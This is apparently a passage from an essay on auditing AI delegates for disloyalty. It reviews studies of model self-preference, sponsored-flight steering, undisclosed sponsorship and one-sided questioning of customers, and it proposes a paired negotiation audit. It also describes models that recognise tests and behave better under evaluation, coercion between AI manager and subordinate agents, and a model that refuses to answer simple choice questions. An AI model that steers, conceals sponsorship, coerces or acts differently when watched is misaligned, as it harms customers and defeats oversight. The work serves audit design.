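Five models (Opus, Gemini, Llama, Kimi and GLM) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Kimi had the largest gap, at 1.8 tokens. It generally accepted 8 guaranteed tokens when choosing for a person but held out for 10 when choosing for itself. The models differed more when choosing for other AI systems. Opus took more risk for another AI than for itself, Llama and Kimi took less, and Gemini and GLM showed no clear difference.

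This is a self-client gap, but it doesn't show that the human loses anything. Mikaelson and colleagues asked the models to estimate what the person would prefer, and most people dislike risk, so the comparison includes a preference effect. A role effect may add to the gap, although its average was close to zero in experiments on people.

Tokens are also worth nothing, so Mikaelson and colleagues ran a second version in which they told the models what the tokens would lead to. Each token meant $10 for a human, while more tokens for an AI system meant either more GPU cores (computing hardware) for its future tasks or stronger "steering" of its future responses towards helpful behaviour. The researchers did not try to convince the models that any of this would happen.

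The models mostly reacted to the prizes by becoming more cautious, but this changed the gap in different ways. Opus became more cautious for itself, by 0.5 tokens when the prize was hardware and 1.1 when it was steering, while money made little difference to its choices for a human. The gap between its choices for itself and for a human therefore shrank from 1.1 tokens to about 0.2 when steering was the prize. Hardware and steering did not change Gemini's choices, but it became more cautious with a human's money, so its gap grew from 0.4 tokens to 1.1. None of the prizes changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. The result depends on which prize the researcher picks for the model, and there is no obvious way to tell which prize corresponds to an estate agent's house.

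It isn't clear that an AI system gains from having more of something like autonomy. An estate agent wants a higher price for his house, but in one of the study's more realistic scenarios, Opus chose to make a guaranteed 14 of every 100 decisions without human review rather than gamble on making either 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45. One reason Opus gave was that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini, offered a guaranteed 34 against the same gamble, worked out the average and gambled. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice. But if Opus's explanation is right, autonomy doesn't motivate it the way money motivates an estate agent.

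Opus's figures need particular care because they vary a lot. When the same question was repeated, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the three other models in that test. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus as "substantially more stable" on this measure, which appears to be a slip, since their appendix explains that lower values are more stable. Showing Opus all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its switching point by 1.5 tokens, more than the 1.1-token gap between its choices for itself and for a human. The comparison between beneficiaries kept the format fixed, so that gap is not just noise, but it could be quite different in another format.

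Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer every time it had to choose for itself, even when the tokens led to nothing. It also refused 69 percent of the time when choosing for a human. The wording seems to cause these refusals, because in the scenario about independence the model refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. An auditor relying on this own-account condition would have nothing to compare with the model's choices for clients.

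### Nineteen ping-pong balls

In the office market that Anthropic ran among its staff, an employee named Mikaela told her Claude agent that it could buy itself one gift for under $5. The agent paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf.

This purchase is weak evidence of what Claude wants, because almost any purchase would have satisfied the instruction. The agent explained its choice by repeating the seller's description of the balls as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". It also gave up nothing to get them, since Anthropic deducted the cost of each purchase from the employee's payment at the end. By contrast, an estate agent who holds out for a better offer on his own house bears the delay himself.

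The agent may also have been acting out what a person would do with a gift of $5. Another Claude agent in the same market apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human chatting online.

### Products from the model's maker

The maker's account is one candidate for an AI system's own account, because the maker can earn money when the model recommends its products. Using it doesn't require believing that the model itself has desires, and the maker also controls how the model is trained.

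In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models favour themselves. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to write one of the names beside each word. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini for 98 percent of the words. Through the API, which other programs use to access the model, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance.

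The website apparently gives the model hidden instructions that begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT. Without them, GPT-4o didn't reliably know which model it was, and readily answered that it was Claude 2.0. Lehr and colleagues could therefore assign it an identity through the API. It favoured GPT over Gemini for 94 percent of the words when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and for 0.2 percent when they told it that it was Gemini. Similarly, it favoured OpenAI over Google for 98 percent of the words as ChatGPT, and for 10 percent when it had a competitor's name.

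Lehr and colleagues tested whether this affects advice by posing as managers with a decision to make. They asked the models to rate a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as a security product and a medical chatbot, each built on one of those two models. The table shows how much higher GPT-4o rated the GPT version than the Gemini version, on a seven-point scale.

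| What GPT-4o rated | Told it was ChatGPT | Told it was Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Job candidate who praised GPT or Gemini | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Security software built on GPT or Gemini | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Medical chatbot built on GPT or Gemini | +0.15 | −0.55 |

Changing the identity makes it possible to separate favouritism from an opinion about quality, much as comparing two payment systems helped to remove doctors' tastes. Let q be the difference in GPT-4o's ratings that has nothing to do with identity, and s the bonus it gives to a product that shares its assigned name. For the medical chatbot,

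q + s = 0.15

q − s = −0.55

so s is 0.35 and q is −0.20. GPT-4o rated the Gemini chatbot slightly safer apart from any favouritism, and being told that it was ChatGPT was enough to reverse the order. This assumes that the bonus is the same size under either name.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Telling them to be neutral barely reduced this preference. The differences are small on a seven-point scale, though Lehr and colleagues note that the models used only a narrow part of the scale. The options had no prices, so a client's loss can't be calculated. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

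Treating the maker's gain as the model's own account is a problem because the favouritism followed the name in the instructions. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-based medical chatbot as safer than the one based on Gemini. In a real hospital, that advice could have lost Google a customer. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore redirect the bias, which isn't usually true of a salesman's loyalty to his employer. OpenAI also earns nothing when a company hires a marketing manager who likes ChatGPT, so favouring that job candidate looks more like a response to flattery than an attempt to serve the maker.

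### Sponsored flights

The operator has the clearest stake of the three, since it chooses the instructions and collects the money. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested prioritising those airlines but did not require it. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to recommend either an expensive sponsored one or a cheaper unsponsored one. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's biases about particular airlines could not explain the results.

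Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment, reports that the sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700. A typical customer who took the advice would pay about $750 more. A 10 percent commission on a $1,350 ticket would earn the operator $135, so the customer would lose over five times what the operator gained in commission. Estate agents and obstetricians showed the same kind of imbalance.

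These figures don't show that the models were trying to earn money for the operator, because they could simply have been following the suggestion. Wu and colleagues therefore varied the commission between 1, 10 and 20 percent, and also varied the customer's wealth. They fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β·(extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ·(commission in dollars)

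α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is how much it weighs the customer's loss, and γ is how much it weighs the operator's gain. The commission on a $1,350 ticket ranges from $13.50 to $270, so an agent that cared about the operator's income should push the sponsor much harder at the higher commission. But γ was close to zero for many models and negative for some, while most responded more clearly to the customer's loss. Wu and colleagues point out that models which nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to do so more often. Even so, the suggestion to favour sponsors seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission.

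Maier and colleagues found that customers could easily protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight from an average of 47 percent to 1 percent for ten open-weight models, and from 53 percent to zero for two older OpenAI models. In Beijing, showing some knowledge of antibiotics protected patients much less. The tasks are very different, but the models' favouritism seems much easier to counter than the doctors'.

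But a customer has to know to ask for the table, and comparing prices doesn't help someone who shouldn't buy the product at all. In another test, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice from an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term, very expensive loans. GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 100 of Maier and colleagues' trials, and the open-weight models did so 96 percent of the time. In Wu and colleagues' version, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. The instructions in that version said to promote the lenders only when necessary for the customer's benefit, so the other models can't be excused as just following instructions.

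### Whose agent is it?

Favouring the operator is disloyal only if the delegate is supposed to be working for the customer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an example from OpenAI's guidelines for its models, in which a shop's assistant declines to talk about a competitor's product. If that assistant were an AI agent, it would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's. A human shop assistant who sells only the shop's goods isn't cheating anyone, as long as the customer knows he works for the shop.

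*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that general assistants compare products for the buyer without regard to any merchant's revenue, and that merchants use separate, openly commercial agents. The travel assistants in Wu and colleagues' experiment fall between these two roles. They worked for the booking site, but a customer who asks for help choosing a flight probably expects advice in her own interest. When the assistants brought up a sponsored flight that the customer hadn't asked about, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average.

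An operator can also profit from a model's recommendation without telling the model that it profits. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explains how, and tests the idea in a synthetic shopping task. Suppose a shop earns more on a laptop that is heavy but has a long battery life. Its assistant asks the customer how much she cares about battery life, but not weight. She answers truthfully, and a second program that knows nothing about the shop's profits recommends the heavy laptop, even though weight matters more to her. Telling the second program who profits and checking whether its choice changes would not reveal why it picked that laptop.

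The sponsorship experiments also lack a real counterpart to the estate agent's own house. The customer is always the buyer, and the researchers test whether a commission changes the advice. This helps measure the incentive effect, but it doesn't show how well the same agent would spend the operator's own money. If the travel site sent an employee on the same trip, the sponsored ticket would cost it $1,350 minus $135 in commission, or $1,215, compared with about $600 for the other ticket. An agent that buys the cheap ticket for the employee and recommends the expensive one to a customer would be acting much like the estate agents Levitt and Syverson describe.

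The operator seems the best of the three candidates because it can gain and lose real money, and its interests can conflict with the customer's in ways that an auditor can calculate. *TourMart* (2026) attempts a commission-based audit of travel agents built on Qwen and Llama models. Telling a model that it will itself gain something is more useful for checking whether it reacts to the name of the beneficiary at all.

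### Motive, or response to a prompt?

A sceptic would object that none of these experiments measures a motive. An estate agent knows he will receive his commission without being reminded, but the models had to be told who would benefit, in a sentence in their instructions. Sentences that should make no difference can also change their choices. When Mikaelson and colleagues only reworded the question, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens, nearly as much as when they changed the beneficiary from the model to a human. These figures exclude the most extreme fifth of the wordings.

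Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish between attitudes to risk that a model might have of its own and those it adopts by imitating people or anticipating what they want. Their experiment can't show which kind a model's answers reflect. Human writing contains many examples of people favouring themselves, so a model trained on it could give a self-serving answer without having interests of its own. It might also recognise that the test is artificial and answer differently from how it would act in a real market.

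Lehr and colleagues argue that the favouritism they found is more than role-playing, because it persisted when the models were told to be unbiased. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also linked pleasant words with "me" when they had no assigned identity. But people write about themselves in flattering terms too, so a model could learn this association from its training text. Lehr and colleagues say their findings do not imply sentience or agency.

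The opposite view is that an auditor doesn't need to know the assistant's motives. A customer who pays $750 too much for a flight is equally worse off whether the assistant wanted to enrich the travel site or only continued a pattern in its instructions. The studies of human agents also measured only results, such as prices and prescriptions, and not motives. Operators also have commercial reasons to write instructions like those in the experiments. Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, though showing an advertisement is different from slanting a recommendation.

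I think this is right for measuring the loss, provided the auditor tests the delegate with the instructions it will have when customers use it. A result obtained with invented tokens, or with a sentence no operator would write, is weak evidence of what customers will get.

The cause matters more when someone wants to fix the problem. If an assistant favours sponsors because a line in its instructions suggests doing so, deleting that line should help at once. But if a company trained its model to prefer certain airlines, the preference would remain even when the instructions don't mention sponsorship. A test comparing instructions with and without a mention of the commission would show no difference, because the model would recommend the expensive flight in both cases.

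## A self-versus-principal audit for AI negotiators and buyers

No published test appears to put an AI delegate through the same negotiation or purchase twice, once for a customer and once for its own side, though a few come close. Mikaelson and colleagues changed who would benefit from a choice, but only for choices between gambles, and they warn that such answers may not predict what a model does as an agent. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom an AI shopping agent worked for. They concluded, as their title puts it, that the assigned role induces bias towards sponsors.

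*TourMart* compares paired purchases, but it varies the commission rather than the buyer. An AI travel agent writes a message recommending a holiday package. A second model plays the traveller and reads the message, and a fixed rule turns its impressions into a yes or no. The same traveller also considers the package after reading only a plain description. When a Qwen model played the traveller, messages from an agent that knew about its commission led to 7.69 more acceptances per 100 pairs.

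This comparison does not cleanly measure the commission's effect. The agent wrote sales talk and the alternative was a list of facts, so an agent that earned no commission might also have persuaded more travellers than the list did. In the 143 pairs, the traveller was also already close to accepting, so the effect would probably be smaller among ordinary bookings.

### One purchase, two buyers

A fuller audit could work as follows. It is a proposal, and nobody has run it in this form.

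The auditor writes each task in two copies that differ only in who gains. Suppose a delegate has to buy a laptop for at most $1,000 from a seller who would go as low as $800. In the customer copy, the laptop is for a customer, who keeps whatever the delegate saves. In the own-account copy, the laptop is for the operator's staff, and the operator keeps the saving.

Both copies also have to state the same aim, such as paying as little as possible and walking away above $1,000. Otherwise the delegate will guess what each buyer wants, as the models did when they chose gambles for a human, and the gap will include a preference effect. The buyers should also seem equally rich. The models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive sponsored flight to an average of 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

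Changes in wording can alter a model's choices even when the meaning stays the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The share of choices for the same option was 4.3 percent in one version and 68.8 percent in the other. The audit therefore needs a third copy as a placebo, in which the saving goes to another customer with a different name. If that changes the price as much as naming the operator does, the gap reflects wording rather than loyalty.

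The delegate handles each copy in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. The auditor runs the copies close together and in random order, in case the operator updates the model halfway through. The auditor also picks at random among several phrasings of the sentence that names the buyer.

Some tasks should ask the delegate to sell, because a delegate that is loyal when selling may not be loyal when buying. All the models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) captured more of the surplus as sellers than as buyers. Pairing prevents this difference from creating a false gap, since both copies of a task have the same role.

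### Commissions and checking

The auditor then runs each pair with and without a commission. Suppose the seller pays the operator 10 percent of the price. If a customer pays $900, the operator earns $90, and a higher price would earn it more. When the operator buys the laptop itself, the commission is only a discount, so it still wants the lowest price. A delegate that serves the operator should therefore bargain harder on the operator's own purchases than on customers' purchases, and a commission should increase the difference.

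The auditor should measure the effect of a commission separately from the effect of an instruction to favour whoever pays it. In *Selective Elicitation*, telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from one product changed none of 40 choices. Telling it to ask the customer about that product's best feature but not its rival's raised the product's share from 40 to 70 percent. The auditor should therefore keep the operator's real instructions in both commission arms and change only whether the seller pays. An extra arm without any instruction to favour sponsors would isolate that instruction's effect.

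If the operator had trained the model to prefer certain sellers, none of these arms would reveal it, because the delegate might overpay those sellers on the operator's account too. The auditor can test for such a preference by shuffling the sellers' names among the same offers. A loyal delegate buys the cheapest suitable laptop regardless of which seller's name is on the offer.

The audit also varies how much the buyer can check. In half the pairs, the delegate reads in both copies that the buyer will see every offer it received. In the other half, it reads that the buyer will see only the final price. Customers can easily miss steering when they have nothing to compare. *TourMart* cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time after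 talking to an AI assistant and 22.4 percent of the time when using an ordinary search page, and most did not notice the steering.

This design separates most of the five effects in the sum. Identical tasks remove the selection effect, and a stated aim removes most of the preference effect. The gap that remains without a commission is a role effect, if the placebo shows that wording doesn't fully explain it. The incentive effect is the amount by which a commission widens that gap. If the commission widens it less when the buyer can see every offer, part of the incentive effect depends on what the buyer doesn't know.

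### The other side of the deal

The seller has to behave the same way in both copies. In Anthropic's office market, Claude Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from buyers using the weaker Haiku model and $18.63 from buyers using Opus. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), the first offer explained most of the variation in the final price, and models from the same family reached agreement more often.

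A fixed program like the one in Liu's negotiation benchmark avoids these problems, as long as it makes the same opening offer in both copies and has no information about who the buyer is. The auditor should write several such programs, because a delegate may be good against only one kind of seller. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business for a year, a model's rank among the 18 tested could shift by as many as 13 places depending on how the suppliers behaved.

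### What to record

The main result is the share of the surplus that the delegate wins for the buyer:

share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − lowest price the seller would accept)

A laptop bought for $880 gives a share of 120 / 200, or 0.60. A task that ends without a purchase counts as zero, including one the delegate abandons, because an average over completed deals would leave those tasks out. The agents in *E-Commerce Bench* closed nearly all the negotiations they finished with honest suppliers, but they never returned to 10.9 percent of the ones they had opened during the year.

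Where several sellers make offers, the auditor also records how far the price paid was above the best offer and how hard the delegate searched. In *TERMS-Bench*, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds on average when it opened as the seller, and won 0.55 of the surplus. GLM 5.1 took five rounds and won at least 0.75. A delegate that contacts nine sellers for the operator and three for a customer is treating them differently, even if the third seller is the cheapest.

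The auditor should count disclosures separately, because a delegate can be fair about price and still conceal things. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended sponsored flights less often than most models in Wu and colleagues' main test, but when it mentioned a sponsored option, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time. The auditor should record what the delegate tells the seller about the buyer and what it tells the buyer about commissions.

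The questions a delegate asks the customer also matter. In *Selective Elicitation*, a language model judged 20 recommendations that followed one-sided questions and found all of them consistent with the customer's answers, although five were clearly worse for the customer than another option. The judge detected the problem only when it assessed whether the questions had covered both products' strengths.

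Finally, the audit needs a standard that doesn't depend on the delegate, because comparing the two copies misses any mistake both make, as happened with financial advisers and their funds. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that, before training for the task, arranged a meeting in 92 percent of its games. It got the best time slot in only 16 percent and a worthless one in 63 percent, and it would probably have done no better for itself.

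An auditor who wrote the seller's program can easily work out the best price. For shopping tasks, the auditor could use ACES, the mock shop from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which randomises product order, prices, ratings and badges. *CAVEAT* (2026) adds a known best product for each user and has the platform favour other products picked at random. Where both sides have private information, the auditor can compare agents with the equilibrium from bargaining theory, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does.

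The table shows invented results for the laptop, as shares of the surplus.

| | Operator's own purchase | Customer's purchase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Commission | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The commission adds 0.06 to the gap, which costs a customer $12 on a bargaining range of $200. But even when the delegate buys for the operator, it pays $76 more than the seller's lowest price. Most of the customer's loss therefore comes from poor bargaining, which the gap alone would not show.

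### How many pairs

For each pair, the auditor subtracts the customer's share from the operator's. If these differences have a standard deviation σ, the number of pairs needed to detect an average gap of δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. With σ = 0.30 and δ = 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 784 pairs.

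A gap of 0.03 is $6 on the laptop, which is small compared with the differences between models. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the best model kept 0.81 of the bargaining range and the worst kept 0.60, while accepting the first quote would have kept 0.50. But a delegate with a 0.03 gap would cost its customers $6 million over a million such purchases.

Comparing the gaps in the two commission arms requires more pairs because both gaps are uncertain, which doubles the variance of their difference. Detecting a difference of 0.03 requires 1,568 pairs in each arm, or 6,272 negotiations in all. Splitting each arm equally between the two levels of checking adds no runs. However, testing whether checking changes the commission's effect by 0.03 requires estimating four gaps with 3,136 pairs each, or 25,088 negotiations in all.

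These figures depend heavily on σ, which is assumed here, so a small pilot should estimate it first. A σ of 0.20 would reduce the number of pairs needed from 784 to about 350, and a σ of 0.40 would raise it to about 1,400.

The formula also assumes that every pair is independent. An auditor who writes 98 tasks and runs each pair eight times gets 784 pairs, but repeats of the same task tend to give similar gaps. With a correlation of 0.1 between repeats, the auditor needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many pairs, or about 1,330, so writing new tasks is better than repeating old ones.

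*TourMart* shows that a small test can miss an effect. With a Llama model as the traveller, the commission messages led to 3.5 more acceptances per 100 pairs, but 143 pairs were too few to rule out chance. With 270 pairs, the estimate was slightly lower, at 2.96, but statistically significant. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore report the confidence interval. With 784 pairs and a σ of 0.30, it extends about 0.02 either way, so even a result of zero is consistent with a loss of $4 per laptop.

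### Reading the results

In the table, a gap means that the operator gets better deals than customers unless the row states otherwise.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, and deals close to the best available | No sign of agency cost in these tasks | Repeat after each update |
| No gap, but poor deals for both buyers | Mistakes the delegate makes for everyone, or a trained preference for certain sellers | Shuffle the sellers' names, then work on bargaining skill |
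| A gap only when the seller pays a commission | Incentive effect | Remove the commission, or hide it from the delegate and test again |
| A gap only when there is a commission and the customer can't see the offers | Incentive effect that relies on the customer's ignorance | Give customers a record of every offer |
| The same gap with and without a commission | Role effect | Look for differences in effort and tone |
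| A placebo gap as large as the main one | Reaction to wording | Rewrite the tasks and start again |
| Customers get better deals than the operator | More care for customers, or less effort on the operator's account | Compare both with the best deal |
| Equal prices, but less search or disclosure for customers | A difference in treatment that these tasks did not turn into a loss | Write tasks where search and disclosure affect the price |

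Hiding the commission from the delegate would not be enough if the operator still controlled the search tool that finds the sellers.

### The company's own purchases

The closest equivalent to estate agents selling their own houses is a company that uses one AI delegate for its own purchases and gives its customers another. Li and Shi mention agents that negotiate with a company's vendors, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to deal with one by one. A travel site could well use one delegate to book its staff's flights and offer another to its customers.

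An auditor would compare the two delegates' models, instructions and tools, then their results. Perhaps the company's own delegate uses a stronger model, is instructed to minimise total cost, and can search every airline. The customers' delegate may use a cheaper model, be instructed to mention partners, and search only the airlines that pay a commission.

Giving customers a cheaper model than the company uses itself isn't necessarily an agency cost. In Anthropic's market, a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less for the same item. If the stronger model cost $5 more per purchase to run, a customer who had to pay for it would prefer the weaker one. If it cost 10 cents more, she would prefer the stronger one, and she might never find out that the company had kept it for itself.

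The results need more careful interpretation because a company's purchases differ from its customers'. The company buys in bulk, plans ahead, and may have suppliers who want to keep its business. The same selection effect arises when agents own better houses than their clients, but here the auditor can remove it by giving each delegate the other's shopping list. The table uses invented figures to show how far above the best available price each delegate might pay.

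| | Company's shopping list | Customers' shopping list |
|---|---|---|
| Company's delegate | 2% | 5% |
| Customers' delegate | 6% | 9% |

The raw gap between what the company and its customers pay is 7 percentage points, of which 3 arise because customers' purchases are harder and 4 because their delegate is weaker. The auditor can then give the customers' delegate the company's model, instructions and tools one at a time to see how much of the 4-point gap each one closes. As with the five effects, these amounts may depend on the order of the changes.

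The exchange has to use simulated sellers, or recorded offers from the time of the real purchases, because live sellers might recognise a large company and offer it a discount whichever delegate it sent.

### What auditors need, and what copying allows

To run the full audit, an outsider needs the exact model version that customers use, its complete instructions, its tools, and the rules those tools use to rank sellers. She also needs the commission contracts, records of purchases by customers and by the company, and permission to run copies against simulated sellers. Without this access, she can still pose as a customer, as the students in Beijing posed as patients, and vary what she appears to know. But she won't see the company's own purchases, and she can only guess at its commissions.

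The operator should also keep a frozen copy of each version of the delegate. When Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight experiment about a month after it was published, they could reach only two of the original 23 models. A customer who disputes a purchase after a year may find that the delegate that made it no longer exists.

An auditor with a working copy of the delegate can have it do the same task as an owner and for a client, with no memory of the other version. No study of people can do this. An estate agent can't sell the same house twice, once as its owner and once for a client, and if he could, he would remember the first sale. Ubel and colleagues had each doctor answer in only one role. The auditor can also rerun the same tasks after the operator changes an instruction, to see whether the change helped.

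However, the copies can behave differently even when the task is unchanged. *Selective Elicitation* reports that the models it used offered no supported way to fix their random choices. One pair therefore reveals little about a task, and the auditor has to repeat the pair to learn whether the delegate would usually choose differently for a customer.

An audit with thousands of runs also covers only one delegate. Levitt and Syverson's house sales involved many agents, so their average was evidence about real estate agents in general. Results for one travel site's delegate are not evidence about a competitor's delegate, or about the next version of the same one.

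### Would the delegate recognise the test?

A delegate that recognises an audit may behave better than it does with customers. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that large language models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and the benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability in the leading models. Nayan and colleagues (2026), cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), conclude from work on open models that this awareness is not one capability, which suggests that a model may recognise one kind of test and miss another.

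Suppose a delegate normally wins 0.06 less of the surplus for customers than for the operator, but wins as much for customers whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the customer runs, the audit will measure a gap of only 0.03.

Models' awareness of being tested is a bigger problem if it differs between the two copies. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes an experiment in which one AI system supervised another. Calling them manager and subordinate instead of peers led to a lot of coercion by models from every developer except Anthropic, but it also made the models more aware of being tested. Telling a delegate that it may keep the money for itself would probably also make it more aware of being tested, because real instructions rarely contain such an offer.

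Using the operator as the own account helps make the task realistic, since companies often buy laptops for their staff. The auditor can also build tasks from real purchase records, then show both copies of each task to fresh sessions of the model and ask whether each looks like a test. If the answers differ between the copies, the task needs rewriting. Discarding the runs in which a delegate mentions a test is a poor substitute, because the delegate may have suspected a test in other runs without saying so.

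These measures may not fool the delegate. Records of real purchases are the best protection because the delegate made those purchases before anyone planned an audit. If customers do much worse in those records than in the simulated tasks, even after adjusting for what they bought, the delegate may have recognized the tasks as a test.

### Modesty, tone and training for the test

Training can teach a model to deny having any interests of its own. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favour themselves, favour someone else or choose a "Balanced" option, and every model chose "Balanced" every time. The researchers then removed that option and asked the models to advise a friend, partly to reduce such hedging. Asking for advice to a friend would not work in an own-account condition, because the model would no longer be choosing for itself.

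A negotiation for the operator avoids much of this difficulty, because the delegate doesn't have to claim anything for itself and the auditor measures the price it pays rather than its reported motives. If the delegate bargains weakly for the operator because it was trained to be modest, customers will appear to be well served, but comparing both prices with the best price will show that both buyers overpaid.

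Naming a different buyer may also change the delegate's manner. Cao, Sun and Yue found in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* that irrelevant descriptions of an agent's gender, race, religion or profession changed its task performance by up to 26 percent. A buyer's manner can greatly affect whether it reaches a deal. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), which tested mostly older models, happy buyers reached a deal with neutral sellers 37 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for neutral buyers and 0.4 percent for angry buyers.

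A seller's program that reads only the offers doesn't respond to tone, so any gap measured with it must come from the offers themselves. Running the same pairs against a language model would show how much tone adds. That part shouldn't be dismissed as measurement error, because customers are worse off if a delegate loses them deals by being curt when it acts for them, even without any intent to favour the operator.

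Once an audit is public, companies can also train their delegates to pass it. Huang and colleagues reduced leaks by training models against an opponent that never learned or changed, so a delegate trained this way might have learned to deal with that particular opponent. Such training is welcome if it makes the delegate treat real customers better, but it might improve the delegate's behavior only in the audit's laptop deals.

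Auditors can publish the method and the scoring but keep the tasks and the sellers' programs secret, and write new ones for each audit. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted something similar in June and July 2025, when each ran some of its internal tests on the other's leading public models. But those were two developers testing each other by agreement, and a travel site may be less willing to let an outsider examine its commissions.

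Real purchases are harder to manipulate. To show a small gap in them, a company would have to get its customers better deals or overpay for its own laptops. It could still use its own delegate for a few minor purchases and have employees negotiate the large contracts, so the auditor should ask for records of all the company's purchases, including those that employees made.
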